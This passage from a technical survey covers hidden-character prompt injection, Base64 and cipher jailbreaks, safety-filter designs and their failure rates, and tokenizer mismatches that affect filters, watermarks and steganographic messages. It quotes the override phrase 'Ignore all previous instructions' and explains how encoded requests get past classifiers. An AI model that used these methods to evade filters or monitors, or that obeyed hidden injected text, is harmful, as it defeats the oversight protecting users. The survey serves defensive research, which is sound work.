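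Google was less concerned when the security company FireTail told it in 2025 that Gemini followed instructions in tag characters. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes Google's reply that the attack "can only result in social engineering", meaning that it works by tricking a person. FireTail found the same weakness in Grok and DeepSeek but not in ChatGPT, Copilot or Claude. In a test published in January 2026, FireTail (2026) hid text behind an emoji. The attack worked on Gemini, and on Grok at the second attempt, but failed on four other chatbots. FireTail gave only a yes or no for each product, so its results are weak evidence of how often the attack would succeed.

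Google has a point, because a model that reliably ignored instructions in emails would be safe from both visible and invisible ones. Google protects Gemini with measures that can work however the attacker hid the instruction, such as removing suspicious links from its replies and asking the user to confirm actions like deleting a calendar event. But invisible text still removes one protection, since some users would notice a strange instruction if they could see it.

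Microsoft found attackers using tag characters for the opposite purpose, to hide words from software while people could still read them. It was searching customers' email for instructions aimed at AI assistants when the number of matching messages jumped from about 21,000 on 8 February 2026 to more than 1.3 million the next day. Volumes stayed high on weekdays for about three months. The messages that Microsoft examined were phishing emails offering business loans and contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding" so that a filter searching for the word would not find it. This seems to have achieved little against Microsoft's own filters, because other checks, such as the sender's reputation, flagged more than 99 percent of the messages.

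### How often models obey text that people can't see

Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, measured this with 30 trivia questions. Each question contained an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer, so the reply showed whether the model had obeyed it. Graves hid the instructions using either zero-width characters or tags. The models received no hint, a note that certain characters contained a hidden instruction, full rules for decoding it, or the full rules with a more aggressive instruction. Graves tested five models with and without a tool for running Python code, and graded 8,308 replies.

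Without hints or the tool, no model obeyed more than 1.1 percent of the time. With the tool but no hints, the rates ranged from 0 to 11 percent. The averages over all the hint levels are much higher:

| Model | Obeyed, without the tool | Obeyed, with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.8% | 49.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6.7% | 51.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.1% | 1.6% |
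| GPT-5.2 | 0.1% | 20.6% |

The tool made such a difference because it let a model decode the characters with a short program. But most of these trials also included a hint in the system prompt, which an attacker who controls only a web page or an email can't edit. The table is therefore better evidence of what models can decode when told to look than of how often an ordinary attack would work. The rates without the hint are more relevant to ordinary attacks.

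The two companies' models were vulnerable to different encodings. With the tool and a hint, GPT-5.2 followed about 70 percent of the instructions in zero-width characters and almost none of those in tags, while Claude Opus 4 followed every instruction in tags and 48 to 68 percent of those in zero-width characters. Graves suggests that the tokenizers or the training data may explain the difference, but did not inspect either company's vocabulary.

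Graves also reports that aggressive wording ("Ignore all previous instructions") raised Claude Sonnet 4's compliance rate from 43.7 to 59.6 percent. That comparison is unfair because the aggressive version always came with full decoding rules, while the polite average includes trials with no hints. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.2 complied less often despite the extra help, which is better evidence that they resist such wording.

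The study records only whether a model followed the hidden instructions, so it does not show how often models warned the user about them. Developers have since released several stronger models, which may be better at both decoding hidden text and refusing to follow it, so the 2026 rates are a poor guide to their behavior.

### What normalization changes

The simplest defence is to convert different versions of a character to a standard one before any other software reads the text. Unicode defines four ways to do this, called normalization forms. Two of them, NFC and NFD, handle characters that can be encoded in more than one way. For example, Å can be stored as a single character or as an A followed by a separate ring. NFC combines the two parts and NFD separates them.

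NFKC and NFKD also replace stylistic variants. For example, both turn 𝔗, a letter from mathematical notation, into an ordinary T (*Stringalign*, 2026). This can destroy meaning, since NFKC also turns 10² into 102. *Data interference* (2025) still uses NFKC to study collections of text, but recommends recording the original characters separately. *TokSuite* (2025) lists some tokenizers that apply NFKC, some that apply NFC or NFD, and some that leave the text unchanged.

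NFKC doesn't turn a Cyrillic а into a Latin one, because they are separate letters and not two styles of the same letter. It also leaves zero-width and tag characters in place. Nemecek and colleagues tested whether NFKC could erase watermarks made of look-alike and invisible characters in 40 language varieties, so their results also show how well it works as a defence. It removed 96 percent of the stylistic variants but left 93 percent of the look-alikes from other scripts.

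### Comparing look-alikes

Technical Standard 39 deals with look-alikes by calculating a "skeleton" for each string:

1. Arrange the characters in the order in which they appear on the screen.
2. Separate accents from their letters, as in NFD.
3. Delete characters that normally have no visible effect.
4. Replace each character with the standard representative of its group of look-alikes.
5. Separate any accents again.

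Two strings X and Y count as confusable if

skeleton(X) = skeleton(Y)

All three versions of "lower" have the same skeleton, because step 3 removes the zero-width space and step 4 replaces the Cyrillic о. The method suits usernames and web addresses, where software can compare a new name with existing ones.

Converting text to skeletons is less suitable for cleaning up a document. The conversion replaces the digit 1 with the letter l, so "A1" becomes "Al", and the Unicode Consortium says that skeletons are not for display. The list of look-alikes, which has about 6,565 entries, also conflicts with NFKC on 31 characters, according to paultendo's *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*. One of them is the old long s (ſ), which looks like an f but which NFKC turns into an s.

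Another test in the standard checks a single string. It lists the scripts each character can belong to and looks for one that they all share. If there is none, the string mixes scripts, as "paypal" does when it contains a Cyrillic а. But Cyrillic has a look-alike for every letter of "scope", so an all-Cyrillic version passes. Flagging every word that has a look-alike in another script would catch that version, but also many genuine Latin and Cyrillic words. The Consortium suggests using context as well. For example, a browser might accept the Cyrillic look-alike of "circle" in a Russian web address but warn the user if it appears before ".com".

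These methods work much better together. When Nemecek and colleagues applied the full skeleton and also replaced stylistic variants and unusual spaces, they could no longer detect their watermark above chance in any of the 40 varieties. A filter could therefore check a heavily simplified copy of a text, while the model and the user keep a more readable one.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text that cleans incoming text before tokenization but is trained on uncleaned data. Cleaning the training data as well made the detector less robust, because it removed the altered examples the detector could learn from.

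### Removing invisible characters or showing them

Microsoft advises companies to strip tag characters and other invisible characters from email before a filter or an AI assistant reads it. A single pass may not be enough, because in some programming languages the leftover pieces can combine into a new hidden character, according to Amazon Web Services' guidance *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling*. The software should therefore repeat the removal until the text stops changing.

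Removing tag characters does little harm. It turns the flag emoji of England, Scotland and Wales into plain black flags, which AWS considers unimportant for most businesses. Microsoft's first search rule raised false alarms on those three flags, so the company had to add exceptions for them.

Removing all zero-width characters does more harm. Combined emoji split into their components, and the Persian for "a letter" becomes "names of". The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" becomes incorrect, and the Sinhala name of Sri Lanka takes a form that the Unicode Consortium calls unacceptable. Such characters are common in ordinary writing. In 22 of the 40 language varieties that Nemecek and colleagues used, the sample of about a thousand translated sentences already contained some of the invisible characters they planned to insert.

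The standard therefore describes contexts in which software can keep a joiner or non-joiner, such as between two Persian letters that would otherwise connect. These rules are for names and web addresses, and the Consortium admits that they are too permissive for Tamil, which needs a joiner in only one case. Graves recommends a narrower filter that looks for patterns typical of hidden messages. This filter would leave ordinary Persian text and emoji intact but could miss a new pattern.

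Software can also keep the characters and make them visible. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the original text with a normalized copy, recording what changed, and displaying invisible characters in program code as codes. This leaves Persian text and emoji intact and would let someone approving an agent's command see what it contains. It doesn't help when an assistant reads an email without a person checking it.

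## Harmful requests written in Base64 or cipher

A code such as Base64 hides the meaning of a text while leaving every character visible, and many language models can read it faster than a person can. If a model can decode a request but its safeguards don't cover the encoded form, it may answer a request that it would refuse in plain English. Researchers use the term "jailbreak" for any attempt to get a model to give answers that its developer trained it to withhold.

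### One word in Base64

Base64 represents data of any kind with 64 common characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits, + and /. Email programs use it to send attachments through systems designed for text. Anyone can decode it, so it does not keep the data secret.

A byte consists of eight bits, each a zero or a one. Base64 regroups the bits in sixes, since six bits can take 64 values, so three bytes become four characters. This is what happens to the first three letters of "lower":

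| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Letters | l, o, w |
| Bytes | 108, 111, 119 |
| The same bytes as bits | 01101100 01101111 01110111 |
| Regrouped in sixes | 011011 000110 111101 110111 |
| As numbers | 27, 6, 61, 55 |
| Base64 characters | b, G, 9, 3 |

The remaining letters, "er", become ZXI=, where the equals sign fills the empty last place. The whole word is bG93ZXI=.

The toy tokenizer splits "lower" into low|er. None of its merges apply to bG93ZXI=, the Base64 form of "lower", so it would split that string into eight single-byte tokens, none of which occur in low|er. A real vocabulary has some longer pieces that occur in Base64 text, but their IDs are unrelated to those of the plain word.

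The Base64 code for a word also depends on where the word starts, so a model can't rely on one fixed code for each word. In plain text, "flower" becomes f|low|er and shares two tokens with "lower". In Base64, "flower" is Zmxvd2Vy and "lower" is bG93ZXI=, which have only the letter Z in common because the extra f shifts all the later bits into different groups.

A Caesar cipher is simpler. It moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. ROT13, the version that moves each letter 13 places, turns "lower" into "ybjre".

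### Safety training that covers less than the model knows

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the usual explanation for why encoded requests can work. A model first learns from an enormous range of text, including plenty of Base64. Its developer then trains it to refuse harmful requests, using a much smaller and less varied set of examples, mainly in plain language. The model may therefore learn to follow instructions in Base64 but not to refuse harmful ones. Wei and colleagues call this mismatched generalization, because the model's abilities extend to a kind of text that its safety training does not cover.

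They tested it with 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests, and labelled the replies by hand. The label "unclear" mostly means the model did not understand the request or answered a different one.

| Model and code | Complied | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude v1.3, Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
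| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude v1.3, ROT13 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

When the same requests were written in plain English, GPT-4 complied with 3 percent of them and Claude with none. There were only 32 requests, so each one accounts for about three percentage points, but the Base64 effect is far too large to be due to chance.

Safety training did carry over to some extent, since both newer models refused most of the Base64 requests. The Base64 rows come from a test in which the models also replied in Base64. When they answered Base64 requests in plain text, GPT-4 complied only 9 percent of the time and Claude never did. Wei and colleagues infer that a model's decision to refuse depends partly on what it has already written.

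Their evidence for the explanation itself is indirect. Neither company had published its training data, so outsiders could not check how much Base64 the safety training contained.

### When a more capable model is more exposed

The explanation implies that a form of text is dangerous if the model can decode it well enough to give a useful answer and no safeguard covers it. Base64 met both conditions for GPT-4, but GPT-3.5 Turbo was protected because it couldn't decode Base64 well enough.

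Making a model larger can therefore create new weaknesses, because the model can read more forms of text but scaling alone does not expand its safeguards. Wei and colleagues argue for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model. For example, a filter built on a model that cannot read Base64 cannot identify the request in a Base64 message.

They also predicted that later models might read ROT13 reliably. In April 2026 the programmer Al Sweigart tried a harmless ROT13 greeting on several chatbots. Sweigart (2026) reports in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* that fast models from OpenAI and DeepSeek, as well as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, all decoded it and replied correctly.

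Models have improved at Base64 in the same way. The 2025 benchmark *Base64Bench* asked models to encode or decode 1,700 harmless strings without tools or written reasoning. Models with about 8 billion parameters were nearly useless, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was exactly right 75.9 percent of the time and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, 65.8 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also perfectly decoded 58 percent of random strings of about 130 characters. It can't have memorised those, so it had probably learned something like the decoding procedure.

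*Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* (2025) found that models could decrypt only the codes that are common in their training text. Stronger models can also be better at refusing. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) notes that reasoning models consider safety while working out what an encoded text means. The 2023 compliance rates are therefore no guide to the models of late 2026, but the problem remains. In August 2026, SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* reported that researchers had found weaknesses of this general kind in Grok and Gemini.

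### How much is due to tokenization?

Encoded text produces rare tokens in unfamiliar sequences, which seems to make it harder for models to understand. In *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, models failed on one very simple cipher, partly because it is rare in training text and partly because it needs 7.93 times as many tokens as the plain version. On the cryptanalysis benchmark, models likewise understood unusual text better when the tokenizer handled it well.

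Filters also depend on familiar text. A harmful request in Base64 contains none of the tokens that a filter has learned to associate with such requests, and none of the words that a simpler filter searches for. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested a filter meant to stop an AI assistant from sending out private data. The filter reduced leaks only from 56.7 percent of trials to 50 percent, because the assistant could encode the data before sending it.

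But a word search works on characters, not tokens, so that failure can occur without a tokenizer. A model that read raw bytes would face the same problem. It would read "lower" as 108, 111, 119, 101, 114 and its Base64 form as 98, 71, 57, 51, 90, 88, 73, 61. It would still have to learn the code from its training text, and its developer would still have to include encoded requests in the safety training.

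Two results from 2023 suggest that tokenization alone doesn't explain why these requests succeed. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 use the same vocabulary, so they received the same token IDs for each encoded request, yet GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely understood the requests, while GPT-4 often complied. An unusual format in plain English, made of only ordinary tokens, got harmful answers 44 percent of the time from GPT-4 and 47 percent from Claude, more often than Base64 did.

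The main cause is therefore the gap between what the model can read and what its safeguards cover. Tokenization can help or hinder these requests because it affects how easily the model or its filter can read a given code. If the tokenizer splits a code in a way that the model finds hard to read, the model is also less likely to answer a harmful request written in it.

### Filters that cannot read and filters that do not act

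A filter can let an encoded request through because it could not read the request, or because it read the request but classified it as safe. More training on verdicts might fix the second problem but not the first. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tried to distinguish these problems in two open filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each written in 19 forms. For every true cipher, each filter blocked at most two of the 100 harmful requests.

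The researchers trained a probe on a filter's internal numbers to tell harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied it unchanged to the encoded versions. If the probe still works on these, the filter has presumably recovered some of their meaning. On one Caesar cipher, the probe's results suggested that Llama Guard had recognised 77 percent of the harmful requests, although it blocked none of them.

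That result was false. The model Llama Guard is based on could not decode this cipher at all, so the probe must have picked up something else. For instance, harmful and harmless requests differed in length, and encoding preserves that difference. The probe's readings passed an ordinary significance test for 17 of the 19 forms in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard. Only three forms in Llama Guard and four in WildGuard passed stricter checks, and none of them was a true cipher.

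The clearest remaining case was text interleaved with invisible characters. Llama Guard seemed to recognise but not block about 8 percent of harmful requests written this way, and WildGuard about 7 percent. For true ciphers, Zhang and colleagues conclude only that their method can't show which kind of failure occurred.

### Training filters on disguised text

If safety training covers too few forms of text, a developer can add more. Anthropic did this for two filters, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The name comes from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about what is allowed. The version for chemical weapons allows explanations of school chemistry but prohibits helping someone obtain restricted chemicals.

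A language model without safety training generates example requests and answers for each rule. Software then changes their form without changing their meaning by translating them, paraphrasing them or applying known jailbreak techniques, sometimes several at once. Another model generates new attacks. The filters train on all these examples and on a large amount of harmless text, so that they learn what to let through.

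One filter reads the request. It learns to block harmful content and attempts to set up a code that would make the answer unintelligible to anyone who had not seen the request. The other filter reads the answer as the model writes it. After each token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful and stops the model if the estimate passes a threshold.

An output filter can check a model's answer however the user wrote the request. If the model decodes a Base64 question and replies in plain English, the filter only has to process ordinary text. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) found that input and output filters easily caught several attacks that succeed more than 90 percent of the time against a model alone. Testing a model without filters can therefore make a product look much more vulnerable than it is.

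In Anthropic's automated tests, the model refused 14 percent of new jailbreak attempts without the filters and more than 95 percent with them. The filters added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model and raised refusals on normal traffic by 0.38 percentage points, or about one extra refusal in 260 requests. The tests mixed many kinds of jailbreak, so the detection rate for encoded requests alone could differ.

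Anthropic also invited 405 people to attack an earlier prototype. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it, and none of them found a universal jailbreak, which is one method that gets detailed answers to nearly all of a set of forbidden questions. That prototype was stricter than the filters with the 0.38-point figure and refused many more harmless requests. Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that people found one universal jailbreak in a bug bounty programme for the first-generation classifiers.

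### Reading the request and the answer together

An output filter has trouble when the answer is disguised too. If a user and a model have agreed to use harmless words for dangerous things, the answer looks harmless to a filter without access to the agreement. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that the 2025 design had this weakness and was also vulnerable to requests whose parts look harmless until the model puts them together.

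Disguising a harmful request can make the model's answer less useful to the attacker. Two such attacks reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2 percent to 32.3 percent and 49 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent, so the model could use little of its knowledge under the first attack. It could use much more under the second, and a better attack could reduce accuracy even less.

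Anthropic's remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads each part of the answer together with the request. It was more robust than the old pair of classifiers but cost 50 percent more. To save money, the company put a cheaper filter in front of it that passes on only suspicious conversations. Many false alarms are acceptable at this first stage because the filter doesn't refuse anything itself.

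In the final version, the first filter is a probe that reads the internal numbers of the model it protects. It works like the probes that look for letter counts, but it uses all the model's layers and produces a score at each token. It averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd value doesn't raise an alarm. In an example with Google's Gemma 3 27B, such a probe needs about 377,000 calculations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate filter with 4 billion parameters.

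When the probe's score passes a threshold, which happens for about 5.5 percent of traffic, the larger filter reads the conversation too. The final score is

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the larger filter's is −3, the weighted sum is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25, so the filter's score outweighs the probe's.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems, including a rebuilt version of the 2025 pair. A serious weakness is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of the eight forbidden questions.

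| System | Cost relative to the 2025 design | Serious weaknesses found | Per 1,000 attempts | Refusals on normal traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 pair | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two filters in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe and filter | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

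The final system is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1 percent to the cost of running the model. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker than it appears from the rates, because it rests on a single weakness found in 198,000 attempts. At the exchange classifier's rate, testers would have found one or two in that many attempts, and at the old pair's rate about four. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system in roughly 1,700 hours, though experts outside the bounty programme found some for the third system.

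Anthropic describes the refusal rate as 87 percent lower, comparing 0.05 with the original 0.38. The drop is about a third when measured against the rebuilt pair.

A probe on the protected model is especially appealing for encoded requests because it reads the model's internal numbers instead of the original characters. If the model decodes a message, the meaning should appear somewhere in those numbers, which would let the safeguard read encoded text nearly as well as the model does. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's errors overlapped less with the larger filter's errors than two separate filters' errors overlapped with each other. However, they did not report a separate test on ciphers, and the false result for Llama Guard shows that a probe can easily respond to something other than meaning.

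Separate filters may have a limit that no training can remove. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Fairoze and others that a filter much faster than the model it protects cannot catch every harmful prompt. Fairoze and colleagues used the idea to defeat four commercial systems and 14 open filters.

### Decoding before screening

Another approach is to turn the request back into plain language before passing it to an ordinary filter. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system built around Llama Guard. The system first tries to decode the text as Base64. If that fails, it checks whether the text is in Zulu, a language that Llama Guard handles poorly, and translates it if so. Otherwise, it tries each Caesar shift in turn until a language detector recognises English.

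They also trained Llama Guard further on jailbreaks, adjusting only 0.05 percent of its parameters. On 18,790 jailbreak attempts of ten kinds, three of which used Base64, Zulu or a Caesar cipher, detection changed as follows:

| System | Detected |
|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 57.65% |
| With decoding | 76.23% |
| With further training | 91.67% |
| With both | 92.09% |

Assuming decoding made no difference to the other seven kinds, it raised detection of the three encoded kinds by about 62 points on average. But after Yang and colleagues trained the filter, decoding added less than half a point overall.

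The combined score for detection and false alarms implies that the trained filter wrongly blocked about 0.9 percent of safe requests, compared with 0.1 percent for the original. The safe requests were ordinary instructions, so these rates don't measure how the system treats harmless Base64.

A decoder also handles only the codes its designer thought of. *The Framing Gap* improved its word filter by decoding text first, which reduced leaks to zero for the encodings the decoder was designed to handle. With three other encodings, 33.3 percent of attempts succeeded, and the filter stopped no attempts that used one of the three.

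Using a language model as the decoder would cover more codes, but the model can miss harmful content. *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), a study of models that also process images, found that the decoding model sometimes summarised a program's harmless-looking structure and left out the harmful request inside it. Screening the original text as well as the decoded version did not solve this problem, though it recovered most of what decoding had lost on attacks that rely on distraction. A developer who adds a decoding step should therefore have the filter read the original too.

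### False alarms on harmless code

A filter trained to flag encoded text will also block people who have good reasons to use it. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters* warns that Base64 strings, hexadecimal numbers and the codes that identify versions of a program can trigger false alarms. When Sweigart sent his ROT13 greeting to Claude Opus 4.6, the filters paused the chat. *Base64Bench* left out three Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5, because they refused the task or triggered the filters too often, even though the strings were harmless.

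An average refusal rate of 0.05 percent can hide this because most users never send encoded text. The rate could be far higher for a programmer who sends it every day, but Anthropic has not published a figure for that group. Filters have also become stricter on some newer models. In June 2026, Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the question "What is protein?" had caused Claude Fable 5 to switch the user to a weaker model, though Fable soon answered normally. Anthropic advises users who send encoded text to explain in the same message what the code is and why they need it.

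## A safety filter that splits text differently from the model it guards

Encoding a request changes its characters, but a filter and a model with different tokenizers can receive different input even when the characters are identical. How much this matters depends on where in the system the filter reads the conversation and whether anyone later needs to know which tokens the model received.

### Five places to read a conversation

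| Where the filter or reviewer looks | What is available there | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Raw text | Every character, including invisible ones | The split that the model received |
| The filter's tokens | The same text in the filter's vocabulary | The model's token boundaries, and any text beyond the filter's length limit |
| The model's token IDs | Exactly what entered the model | What the model made of it |
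| The model's activations | Some of what the model has worked out | The exact wording, and anything outside the probe's training |
| Decoded output | The words the user will see | The IDs the model chose, and any meaning that depends on the request |

A real message marker and an imitation can look identical as text. If a user types the characters of a special token, a well-configured tokenizer turns them into several ordinary tokens, but these decode to the same text as the special token.

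A filter on the output also has to wait for text to check, and *SentGuard* (2026) describes the trade-off in how long it waits. Checking after every token allows the earliest stop, but it takes one filter call per token and often means judging an unfinished phrase. Waiting for the whole response gives the filter full context but is too late to stop the model partway. SentGuard checks at the end of each sentence and shows the user only sentences that have passed. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a filter built on a small Qwen3.5 model, reduces the computation needed for frequent checks by calculating a score at every token in a single pass instead of writing out a verdict each time.

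A filter that checks a model's output token by token may have to redo work if the two use different tokenizers. Suppose the model writes "lower" as lo|w|er and the filter uses the toy tokenizer from the first section. After the model's first token the filter has "lo", but after the second its tokenizer produces "low", so the filter has to replace a token it has already processed. Training data has a similar problem, because a label such as "unsafe from token 57 onwards" can point to a different place in the text under another tokenizer. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) avoids this by attaching each label to the decoded text up to that point.

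### How far apart two tokenizers can be

In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) measured how differently text is tokenized by a small classifier based on DeBERTa, an older language model, and by the much larger Llama Guard 3. For 100 random sequences of DeBERTa tokens, Llama Guard's tokenizer produced 1.729 times as many tokens on average, so a sequence of 20 became about 35. The ratio is probably lower for ordinary prose, because tokens drawn at random are mostly rare ones that another vocabulary is less likely to contain.

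Leong suggests that this mismatch may explain why attacks on one classifier transfer poorly to the other. An automated search found 50 short strings that made DeBERTa rate harmful prompts as safe. None of them made Llama Guard do so, though some lowered its estimated probability that a prompt was unsafe from about 99 to 81 percent. The search builds each string from DeBERTa tokens, but Llama Guard splits the same characters into different tokens.

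Leong did not test this explanation, and another result in the study suggests that it is not the main one. For 49 prompts that DeBERTa wrongly rated as safe after an attack, Leong checked whether a second classifier's score differed enough from DeBERTa's to raise an alarm. Llama Guard's score did for 37 prompts, and the Text-Moderation classifier's score did for 46. Text-Moderation has the same base model as the DeBERTa classifier, so it presumably splits text the same way. Attacks can therefore fail to transfer even when the tokenizers match.

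Even a safety filter that uses the same tokenizer as the model it guards can miss harmful text that is split into tokens in an unusual way. *Adversarial Tokenization* (2025) found this with two safety models that share their tokenizers with Llama 3 and Gemma 2.

### Why re-tokenizing can change the tokens

Tokenizing a text x and decoding the result normally returns the same text, so dec(enc(x)) = x. But decoding a token sequence a and tokenizing the result returns the same sequence, enc(dec(a)) = a, only if a is canonical. Models sometimes write a non-canonical sequence, such as lo|w|er, which has the IDs 10, 2, 12 in the toy vocabulary. These decode to "lower", but tokenizing "lower" gives the canonical sequence low|er, with the IDs 11, 12. *T1* (2026) calls this mismatch "token drift".

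Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that writes "nobody" as two tokens, no|body, though its tokenizer has a single token for the word. They generated 1,000 texts of each length with three models, decoded and re-tokenized them, and counted how many then had different tokens.

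| Tokens generated | Llama 2 7B, English | Swallow 7B, Japanese | Qwen2.5 7B, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 8.7% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 9.6% | 18.1% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 34.2% | 66.4% |

The share of tokens that differed never exceeded 0.56 percent, but a long text is more likely to contain at least one. If each token had a 0.19 percent chance of starting a mismatch, the share of affected texts after n tokens would be 1 − 0.9981ⁿ, or about 17 percent at 100 tokens and 53 percent at 400, which is close to the results for Llama 2.

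Some mismatches disappear as the text continues. The Japanese character 誕, for example, takes two tokens in GPT-4's vocabulary. After the first, the text ends in an incomplete character, which doesn't convert back to the same ID. The second token completes the character and removes the mismatch. With Swallow and Qwen2.5, more than 80 percent of the tokens that caused a mismatch when the model wrote them no longer did so by the end of the text, compared with 9 percent for Llama 2.

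Other models and tasks produce far fewer mismatches. Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, checked 2,048 answers to arithmetic and maths questions in each of 12 settings. In two settings, both using a very small Qwen2.5 model on school maths problems, re-tokenizing changed the tokens in 4.1 and 5.2 percent of answers. In the other ten, it changed them in no more than 0.4 percent. It never changed more than 0.08 percent of the tokens. In 201 of the 274 places where the tokens differed, the tokenizer had merged pieces that the model wrote separately. In another 65, it had moved a boundary without changing the number of tokens.

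Dong and Qin also left out answers that stopped in the middle of a character or spelled out a special token. Yan and Murawaki counted such cases, and some of the mismatches they found occurred because Llama 2 tends to write out its start and end markers.

### Watermarks and hidden messages

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a developer adds to a model's output so that software can later recognise it. In one common design, the previous token determines a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the model gives those tokens slightly higher scores. A detector receives only the finished text. It tokenizes the text, works out the green list at each position and counts the green tokens. If G of T tokens are green, the usual score is

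z = (G − T/2) / √(T/4)

With 150 green tokens out of 200, z is 50/√50, or about 7.1. Suppose the model wrote no|body, and both tokens and the one after them were green. The detector finds the single token "nobody" instead, which has an even chance of being green. The next token also has an even chance, because its green list now depends on a different predecessor. On average the detector counts 148 green tokens out of 199, and z falls to about 6.9.

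Yan and Murawaki prevent this by checking for mismatches while the model writes. Many mismatches disappear on their own, so the software waits for a few more tokens (two for Llama 2, ten for the other models). If the mismatch remains, the software goes back and makes the model generate a different token. They tested this on four watermarks in 200-token texts from Llama 2. AUROC, their measure of detection, is the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an unmarked one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

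| Watermark | Strength, before and after the fix | AUROC, before and after | AUROC with about 40% of tokens resampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeftHash | 7.58, 7.73 | 0.996, 0.996 | 0.878, 0.879 |
| SelfHash | 7.33, 7.44 | 0.999, 0.999 | 0.812, 0.820 |
| Unigram | 7.76, 7.77 | 0.998, 0.995 | 0.912, 0.910 |
| Gumbel | 21.43, 23.60 | 0.952, 0.956 | 0.843, 0.880 |

The fix made every watermark stronger, but detection of unedited text hardly changed. Only the Gumbel watermark became clearly easier to detect after editing. As expected, Unigram gained least. It uses the same green list throughout, so a changed token doesn't affect its neighbours.

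A watermark detector adds up evidence from hundreds of tokens, so it can tolerate a few wrong ones. Steganography, which hides a message in ordinary-looking text, is much less tolerant. The receiver recovers the message from the exact sequence of tokens, so one wrong token can spoil everything after it. Without a fix, a 128-bit message came out wrong about 10 percent of the time with Llama 2, 5 percent with Swallow and 7 percent with Qwen2.5.

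### Records kept only as text

Many developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes the tokens in good answers more probable. If the system stores the answers only as text, training may adjust the wrong tokens. In Dong and Qin's example, the model generates "The" as two tokens, T|he, but the trainer re-tokenizes the text as the single token "The" and adjusts that token's probability instead.

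They measured how sensitive training is to such changes by comparing the adjustments to the model's weights, ΔW₁ and ΔW₂, from two versions of a batch of answers:

c = ‖ΔW₁ − ΔW₂‖ / ½(‖ΔW₁‖ + ‖ΔW₂‖)

They then divided this by the value of c for two entirely different batches. When they split about one token in 25 in a small model learning addition, the result was 0.556, so changing the tokens moved the update more than half as far as changing the data would. Splitting an early token had 1.65 times the effect of splitting a late one.

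Real re-tokenization affects far fewer tokens than that, and the evidence that it harms the finished model is weak. Dong and Qin ran 18 pairs of training runs, in which one model trained on the original tokens and the other trained with a tenth of them split. The model with the original tokens scored higher at the end of training in 14 pairs. Its average lead across all 18 was 1.6 percentage points, but the 95 percent interval runs from −1.2 to 3.8, which includes zero.

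AI agents have more ways to lose the original tokens, because the software around the model repeatedly sends the conversation back to it as text. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrote "having" as h|aving and received it as hav|ing at the next step. The paper also reports that Qwen's conversation template can drop a marker from the model's earlier reasoning, and that software that reformats the model's commands to other programs can change spaces and punctuation. In cases that Dong and Qin constructed, reapplying a conversation template preserved the text in only two of six, and rewriting a command preserved it in none of nine.

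The same losses affect anyone investigating an incident from a text log. If an unusual split or a special token contributed to the model's behaviour, rerunning the conversation from the log will give the model different input, and the investigator may not see the failure.

### Logging, cleaning and sharing a tokenizer

The direct remedy for incomplete records is to save the token IDs when the model receives or produces them. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a training system that does this throughout and tokenizes only new messages. *Polar* (2026) points out that this isn't always possible when another company hosts the model, since the company may return only text.

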